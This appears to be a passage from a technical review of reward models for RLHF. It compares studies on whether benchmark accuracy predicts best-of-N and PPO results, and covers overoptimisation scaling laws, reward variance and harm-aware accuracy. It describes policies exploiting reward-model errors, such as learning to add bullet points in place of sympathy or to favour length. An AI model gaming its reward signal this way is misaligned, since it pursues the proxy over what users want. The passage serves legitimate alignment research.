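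For the best-of-N test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selected responses was 0.87. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation may therefore be lower for the best current models.

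They also used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, then measured its average score on nine test sets. The average was 54.1 before training. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the language model and the training prompts.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
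| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. But without the three deliberately poor ones, it is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained some of the worst language models. Among the nine in the first row, it is about −0.25, and their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points although their benchmark scores differ by 19. These results come from the best version saved during each run, so they would not show any later decline.

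The three Llama-based reward models did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but barely improved the language model in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same base model, but had different training afterwards. One comparison nearly isolates this effect, because it keeps the preference data, learning rate and number of passes the same:

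| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (first run) | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (second run) | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

The Llama-based reward model was better at choosing among the language model's original responses but trained the language model less well, so inaccuracy on those responses can't explain the difference. The reward model may become less accurate as training changes the responses. Its scores may also give a weaker training signal, since Razin and colleagues found that training depends on reward variance as well as accuracy.

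The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL penalty, and four other sets of scores, including those from the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern. However, the evidence that lineage matters comes from one language model and three mismatched reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using that reward model directly.

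### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer evaluators are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each as the judge to train a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The reward rose steadily under both judges, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

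Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons for their preferences. Suppose a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points has chosen correctly, which raises its ranking accuracy. But a language model trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

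They call this spurious correctness and measure it in three steps:

- Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, writes a reference explanation of the right verdict. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, it combines comments from human annotators. On the other two, it sees only the right answer and has to justify it.
- Gemini then picks out the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the judge's own explanation names them.
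- The fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right.

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict in 74.1% of comparisons, but 40.0% of those verdicts had the wrong reasons. Its fidelity score was therefore $74.1 \times 0.60 \approx 44.5$. RRM-32B was right slightly more often, at 74.7%, but its fidelity score was only 30.6.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each of seven judges (RRM-32B and six based on Qwen3) and averaged each trained model's results on eight test sets. On HelpSteer3, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and this average was 0.366, compared with 0.947 for the fidelity score. With only seven judges, a single one can substantially change the correlation, so the table also shows the correlations without RRM-32B.

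| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score does better either way, but most of its advantage comes from a single judge. That judge is still important, because its accuracy did not indicate that it would damage the language model.

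The training method, also called R-Align, applies the same check while training a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the reasons because calling Gemini throughout training would cost too much. For comparison, Lai and colleagues trained otherwise identical judges with a reward for the verdict alone.

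| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Language model's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

This is better evidence than the correlations because only the judge's reward changed. At both judge sizes, checking the reasons barely affected the judge's accuracy but raised the language model's score by more than 2 points. Smaller differences in fidelity are less informative. Verdict-only training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the language model trained with it scored slightly higher than one trained with the original judge (59.4 against 59.1).

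The method also depends heavily on the reference explanations, most of which come from a language model. There may be several good reasons for preferring a response, and a judge that gives a good reason different from the reference would lose credit. Lai and colleagues found that Gemini's assessments agreed closely with those of human annotators, but they checked only 53 examples, all from Qwen3-14B.

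### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its benchmark predicts results much better than two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of answers of similar general quality, where one answer follows a particular user's criteria and the other avoids them.

To test the benchmark, they used six reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO, with a very small language model of half a billion parameters. A larger language model then judged how well the resulting answers met each user's criteria. The best figures they report, 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, are not ordinary correlations. They are values of NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which compares two rankings and gives most weight to the top places:

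$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is 6 if the reward model the benchmark ranks $i$th gave the best result in practice, 5 if it gave the second best, and so on. $Z$ is the total for a perfect ranking, about 94.6. Ranking the best reward model first contributes 63 of that total, so a benchmark that does this gets an NDCG of at least about 0.90, even if it ranks the other five in reverse order.

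The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B first, but the rank correlations across all six reward models were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The earlier benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ma and colleagues calculated narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these don't account for the small number of reward models.

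The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, was right only 54% of the time but trained the second-best language model. That model scored 0.329, just behind the best at 0.333, while the other four scored between 0.077 and 0.165. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the rank correlations rise to 0.7 and 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost any conclusion about how well accuracy predicts results.

The new benchmark also had an advantage over the earlier ones because the same personal criteria defined both its right answers and success in the final test. This makes sense for a developer who wants to satisfy those criteria, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict success by another measure.

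### Mathematics and code

Ground truth is easier to establish in mathematics and programming, because a program can check a final answer or run the code. Learned evaluators still make many mistakes. Frick and colleagues tested them on pairs of solutions by the same language model, one correct and one incorrect. One evaluator, InternLM2-7B, preferred the correct solution in 73% of the mathematics pairs but only 44% of the programming pairs, which is worse than guessing. In best-of-N tests on the programming problems, many reward models picked worse solutions as N increased.

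In Malik and colleagues' tests, an evaluator's benchmark score for mathematics predicted best-of-N results especially well on both mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict. Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between an evaluator's accuracy on mathematics prompts and the language model's improvement on them with best-of-N, but only 0.15 with PPO. They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

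Lai and colleagues report a case in which a more accurate judge produced a weaker language model. Verdict-only training raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The language model trained with the improved judge scored 58.3 on a 2025 mathematics competition and 47.4 on coding problems, while the one trained with the original judge scored 64.8 and 48.8. The R-Align judge had nearly the same accuracy as the improved judge, 89.8%, but the language model trained with it scored 64.2 in mathematics and 51.5 in coding.

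The competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of 6.5 points is about two problems. The training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and the language model had scored 67.6 in mathematics before this training. Some of the loss may therefore come from practising a different kind of task rather than from the evaluator's mistakes. These evaluators also have to judge ordinary conversation, so verifiers trained only to check solutions may behave differently.

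### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Evaluators | Use | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | Best-of-N | Simulated ground truth | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | PPO | Simulated ground truth | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven test sets | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine test sets | 0.72 |
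| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight test sets | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model judge | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model judge | 0.37 (ranks) |

Part of the disagreement comes from how strongly each method optimises. Suppose a reward model's score is the ground-truth reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the reward model's accuracy is $a$, best-of-N delivers this share of the improvement that the true reward would give:

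$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the improvement, 75% gives 71%, and 90% gives 95%, whatever the value of $N$, so in this simple case a developer needs to know only the accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared this noise model with real optimisation, and it fitted well for some choices of ground truth. For others, the ground-truth reward fell noticeably as optimisation got stronger, even with proxies of similar accuracy, so the errors in those cases can't have been independent noise.

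Best-of-N limits the damage from such errors because it can only choose among responses sampled from the original language model. With $N = 16$, the KL divergence from that model is about 1.8 nats. PPO can move much further from the original model, especially without a KL penalty. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues used one.

Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results best when it was measured on comparisons between top and middling responses. PPO pushes the language model towards responses near the top of the range, so the reward model's mistakes there do more harm. For best-of-N, comparisons between middling and poor responses were the most useful. Accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results when Wen and colleagues reworded more of the test prompts.

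The correlation also depends on which evaluators the researchers include, as it does with dynamics models. Lai and colleagues' judges had accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, a range of only 3.4 percentage points. Wen and colleagues widened the range by flipping labels, and Malik and colleagues' three deliberately poor reward models had the same effect. A wide range is appropriate for testing whether accuracy matters at all, but a developer choosing between good evaluators faces a narrow range, where the evidence is much less encouraging.

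Simulated ground truth probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. Wen and colleagues' reward models all came from the same language model and differed mainly in their flipped labels, so they probably made many of the same errors. If all ten overrated long answers, the simulated ground truth would overrate them too, and the experiment could not detect the error. The reward models also shared a lineage with the policy, which removes the mismatch that hurt Malik and colleagues' PPO results.

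Accuracy can also fail to predict how well a reward model selects training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. Adding 100 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves ranking accuracy and best-of-N choices unchanged, but it moves all of those responses to the top of the combined list. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared matched reward models trained with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without this information was slightly more accurate, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each model selected its top 30% of responses, people had rated those chosen by the model trained with the information 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. This experiment measured the quality of the selected data, not of a language model trained on it.

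An average over a benchmark may also hide the failures that matter most. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's shortcomings, predict results better than average performance does. Some errors may be harmless or helpful in training, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes accuracy measures that account for harm.

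## Why can an accurate reward model be a poor training signal?

Ranking accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks responses correctly, but not which responses it misranks or how far apart its scores are. A single mistake on the wrong response can ruin the language model being trained. A reward model that makes no mistakes can still score responses so close together that the language model learns slowly, and a less accurate reward model then gives better results.

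### How far the comparison with dynamics models goes

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extended the idea of objective mismatch from dynamics models to reward models. It presents an argument, with no experiments. Lambert and Calandra say that engineers treat a rising reward as proof that the language model is improving, although nobody has shown that the reward model's score keeps tracking the results people care about. They suspect that this mismatch caused some of the odd behavior of chatbots at the time, such as Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

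The main similarity is exploitation, since planners and policy-gradient training both turn up overrated options along with good ones.

Compounding errors mostly disappear in standard RLHF. As Lambert and Calandra point out, it is a contextual bandit problem, with a single action per prompt, so one prediction error can't feed into the next. This changes if the language model acts over many turns, because its later inputs then depend on its earlier outputs.

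A reward model outputs only a score, so it also has no irrelevant bit to predict. But its training loss still includes every comparison in the data, even those between responses that the policy will never write.

The KL penalty gives some protection that a planner usually lacks. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and every other response scores 0. The ideal policy for the penalised objective gives this response a probability of one half only if it scores about $13.8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty therefore keeps the policy away from rare overrated responses, but also from rare excellent ones.

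The last difference makes reward models harder to correct. A robot soon observes the real next state, but developers learn a response's true reward only if a person reads and judges it. Lambert and Calandra conclude that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning won't carry over directly, because those methods can use a true reward from the environment. Developers instead rely on separate tests of the finished language model, which may not match what users want either.

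### One mistake out of a hundred

Suppose a language model can give 100 responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A reward model ranks the worst response first and the other 99 in the correct order. It misorders only the 99 pairs that include the worst response, out of 4,950 pairs in total, so its ranking accuracy is 98%. But a policy fully optimised against this reward model always gives the worst response.

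Weaker optimisation does much less damage. Here is what happens with best-of-N:

| N | Chance that the sample includes the worst response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 82 |
| 100 | 63% | 36 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 0 |

The same reward model is very useful at $N = 10$ and harmful at $N = 100$, so a developer can't judge from its accuracy alone whether to use it.

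Conversely, a reward model that ranks the best of 100 responses first and the other 99 in reverse order has a pairwise accuracy of only 2%, but full optimisation against it picks the best response.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward we lose by using the policy that is best under the learned reward instead of the one that is best under the true reward.

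A short calculation shows why the guarantee fails. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the data, and let $q$ be the share of the data that the rarest response makes up. The optimiser picks a worse response only if the reward model overrates that response, underrates the best one, or both, by enough to cover the difference between them. Each of these errors adds at least $q$ times its size to the average, so

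$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{q}$$

With 100 equally common responses, an average error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.1. But if a response is missing from the data, $q$ is zero and the bound no longer limits the regret. Missing responses are normal in language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token responses, and a dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

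A reward model has to generalise from the responses it has seen, and this can go wrong even when the reward function is linear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao. They showed that maximum-likelihood training on comparisons converges to the true function as the data grow, but a policy trained on the estimate can still fail.

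### Overoptimisation

In real training, too, the true reward can rise at first and then fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

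They found that the gold score depends on how far the policy has moved from where it started. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The second formula returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on results up to $N = 1{,}000$ and used it to predict results up to $N = 60{,}000$, which is a good test because they had chosen the form of the curve by trial and error.

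Independent noise like that in Wen and colleagues' model can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean a higher expected reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Accuracy still mattered in their results. Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. But these proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

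The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but it did not change the gold score at any given distance, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent win rates from declining.

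Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

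where $p$ is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats, and moving further from the starting policy doesn't raise the limit. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it by only 44%.

They tested the predicted dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold score rose almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses, but didn't train a policy. They also used the gold score to choose the best $N$, which a developer with real users can't do.

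In this theory, optimising too hard wastes effort but does no harm. The ideal scorer gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average score always equals its expected true reward. Real reward models don't score responses this way, so optimising against them too hard can lower the true reward, as Gao and colleagues found. Similarly, in the earlier discussion of dynamics models, a Bayesian agent avoided the risky action because it accounted for its uncertainty.

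### Scores that are too close together

Razin and colleagues studied a different problem, which can arise even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Policy-gradient training compares each response's score with the average, so the policy hardly changes when all the likely responses have nearly the same score.

We can see this in a simple policy that has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A higher logit means a higher probability. If $V$ is the policy's average score, then raising the logit of response $y$ changes $V$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,[r(y) - V]$. Squaring these rates and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient:

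$$\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,[r(y)-V]^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,[r(y)-V]^2$$

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The right-hand side is the reward variance, so when the variance is close to zero, the gradient is too.

A reward model can rank responses accurately even when the variance of its scores is arbitrarily small. Suppose its scores range from −1 to 1, but every response the policy is likely to write scores between 0.500 and 0.501. The policy will learn very slowly even if the model ranks every response correctly.

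Multiplying every score by 100 would raise the variance but may not help in practice. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate can be mostly noise. Larger scores amplify this noise along with the gradient. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

They proved three theorems about training time. The first concerns the time $t$ that the policy needs to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount:

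$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance at the start})^{1/3}}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small at the start, and Razin and colleagues showed that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The constant $C$ shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the theorem gives only a weak lower bound on training time when responses are long.

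The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. With 100 possible responses, the inaccurate model's accuracy can be only 2%, like that of the reversed ranking above. This model works because it scores one excellent response far above all the others. The training time is at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is that response's starting probability, so training is guaranteed to be quick only if the policy already writes the response occasionally.

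The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, because the same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's likely responses and similar scores to another's. This may help explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' PPO tests. The second and third theorems assume a separate logit for every response, and all three assume exact gradients.

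Best-of-N doesn't have this problem. It uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which Pythia had written, and off-policy pairs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on the same scale and trained Pythia with each reward model.

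The last column ranks the reward models by how much they raised the true reward after one epoch. This ranking follows from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
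| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model increased true reward less than training with four of the five inaccurate ones. Across all six models, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

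These correlations depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which Razin and colleagues built to have high accuracy and low variance. The other five were trained in the usual way, and ranking them by variance gives the same order as ranking them by on-policy accuracy. Both measures have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain in true reward, so we can't tell from these five models which one matters. The experiment shows that low variance can cancel out the benefit of perfect accuracy, but not how often ordinary training produces a reward model like that.

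Off-policy accuracy was a poor predictor even among those five reward models, with a rank correlation of −0.3. The model that scored highest on it came last. Public benchmarks mostly measure this kind of accuracy, because their responses come from language models other than the one being trained.

The advantage of high variance may also be temporary. In roughly the first two epochs, training on one of the learned reward models improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence. Developers therefore have more reason to care about variance in short runs than in long ones.

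In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much.

### Errors that help

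Reward variance at the start of training doesn't determine what happens later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examines how the policy changes during training and proves that some errors in the reward make the true reward rise faster.

Suppose a policy can write three responses:

- an excellent one with a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%
- a mediocre one with a true reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 89%
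- a bad one with a true reward of −1 and a starting probability of 10%

The average reward is 0.622. Training on the true reward raises the excellent response's logit at a rate of $0.01 \times (1 - 0.622) \approx 0.004$ and the mediocre one's at $0.89 \times (0.8 - 0.622) \approx 0.158$. The mediocre response's logit rises about 40 times as fast because the policy produces that response so much more often. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the excellent response becomes less likely, at first by about 12% per unit of training time.

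Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the excellent response is above it, so the excellent response's probability grows from the start, by about 4% per unit of time.

The main theorem generalises this example. If the excellent response is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the mistaken reward. With the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response. The gradient then almost vanishes because nearly all the policy's responses get the same score.

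The theorem guarantees only a modest advantage for the fast route. If the excellent response starts with probability $p$, the slow route takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, and the fast route takes at most on the order of $1/p$. Even when $p$ is one in a million, $p^{-14/13}$ is only about three times $1/p$. The real difference may be larger, since these are only bounds.

In this example, choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have meant choosing the wrong one. The initial variance is 0.29 with the true reward and 0.04 with the mistaken reward, but the mistaken reward works better. The variance under the true reward collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

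The theorem also assumes that making one response more likely has no direct effect on the logits of the others, which isn't true of neural networks. If the mediocre and excellent responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the excellent one, and penalising the mediocre one might stop the policy from ever reaching the excellent one. If their gradients conflict, the delay gets worse.

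The paper sorts reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more likely than the best one | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A response has the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
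| A very unlikely response has the wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more likely than the best one | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

A very unlikely response can become harmful if training lasts long enough. The proof requires the response's starting probability to shrink exponentially as training time grows. If the worst response in the 98% example had a starting probability of one in a billion, it would hardly affect a short run, but unlimited training would still converge on it.

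The theory suggests that partial credit can hinder training on tasks that a program can check. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports an experiment in which the language model Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions at once, each a requirement such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

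Partial credit sometimes works better than a strict reward. In some tests with unequal instructions, the half points worked and the strict reward failed. The strict reward also gives the language model almost nothing to learn from if the model almost never gets everything right at the start.

### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors are harmless, a measure of accuracy shouldn't count them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a small change to ranking accuracy. For each prompt $x$ in a test set $S$, people prefer one response, $y^+$, to one or more others, $y^-_k$. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average score that the reward model gives to the language model's own responses to that prompt. Harm-aware accuracy is then

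$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without $\bar V(x)$, this would be ordinary ranking accuracy.

For example, suppose the preferred response scores 0.5, the rejected one scores 1, and the average score is 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would generally make neither response more likely. If the rejected response scored 3, both measures would count it as a mistake.

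The change can also hide real faults. A reward model that scores every response in the test set below the language model's average gets a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, even if it ranks them in reverse order. If some of those responses are excellent, training will steer the policy away from them.

The test of this measure used each of 13 reward models to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times per combination. ArmoRM again defined the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually achieved more of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Changing the measure to give more weight to responses the language model was likely to write didn't consistently help.

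All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these results is convincing for any single language model. The measures did much worse when the test pairs came from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

Harm-aware accuracy excludes wrong rankings that probably don't affect training, much as the decision-relevant prediction error that Wang and colleagues measured in their gridworld excludes errors in variables that don't affect the task. Harm-aware accuracy is easier to apply, because a developer can estimate $\bar V(x)$ by sampling from the language model, without listing what is relevant. But the errors it excludes depend on the language model at the start of training. As training raises the average score, a response that was above the average can fall below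 it, which changes the set of harmful errors.

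## Do fresh data and caution about uncertainty work for reward models?

Model-based agents can reduce exploitation by collecting new data with the current policy and by relying less on the model where its predictions seem uncertain. Developers have tried both with reward models. Fresh labels brought large gains in simulated tests, where the labels were correct by design. Uncertainty estimates have helped less reliably, because they often miss errors that come from the labels or from the underlying language model.

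Each remedy for dynamics models has a rough counterpart:

| Dynamics model | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Collect transitions with the current policy | Label the current policy's responses |
| Weight old transitions by their relevance | Weight old comparisons by their relevance |
| Penalise disagreement within an ensemble | Do the same with several reward models |
| Keep simulations short, as in MBPO | Keep the policy near a reference with a KL penalty |

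### Retraining on the current policy's responses

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole RLHF procedure four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it, starting each time from the original language model.

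With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, even with reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. These models had no more training data than the first, so their advantage came from which responses the labels covered. Pooling all the comparisons worked best. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

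The experiment had no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, so it doesn't show whether fresh labels help more than additional labels on those responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal numbers of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model and used a larger reward model in place of human raters. One version collected all its labels on the original policy's responses. Another retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both after every 64.

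The best version also used uncertainty to choose what to label, but not to lower any rewards. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and selected the pair whose outcome was most uncertain according to 100 small networks attached to the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of the fixed reward model with 200,000.

Part of this gain may come from a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues added to every training signal. The constant prevented the collapse that earlier methods of continuous updating eventually suffered, but the version with a fixed reward model did not have it. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, which is well beyond the range of their data.

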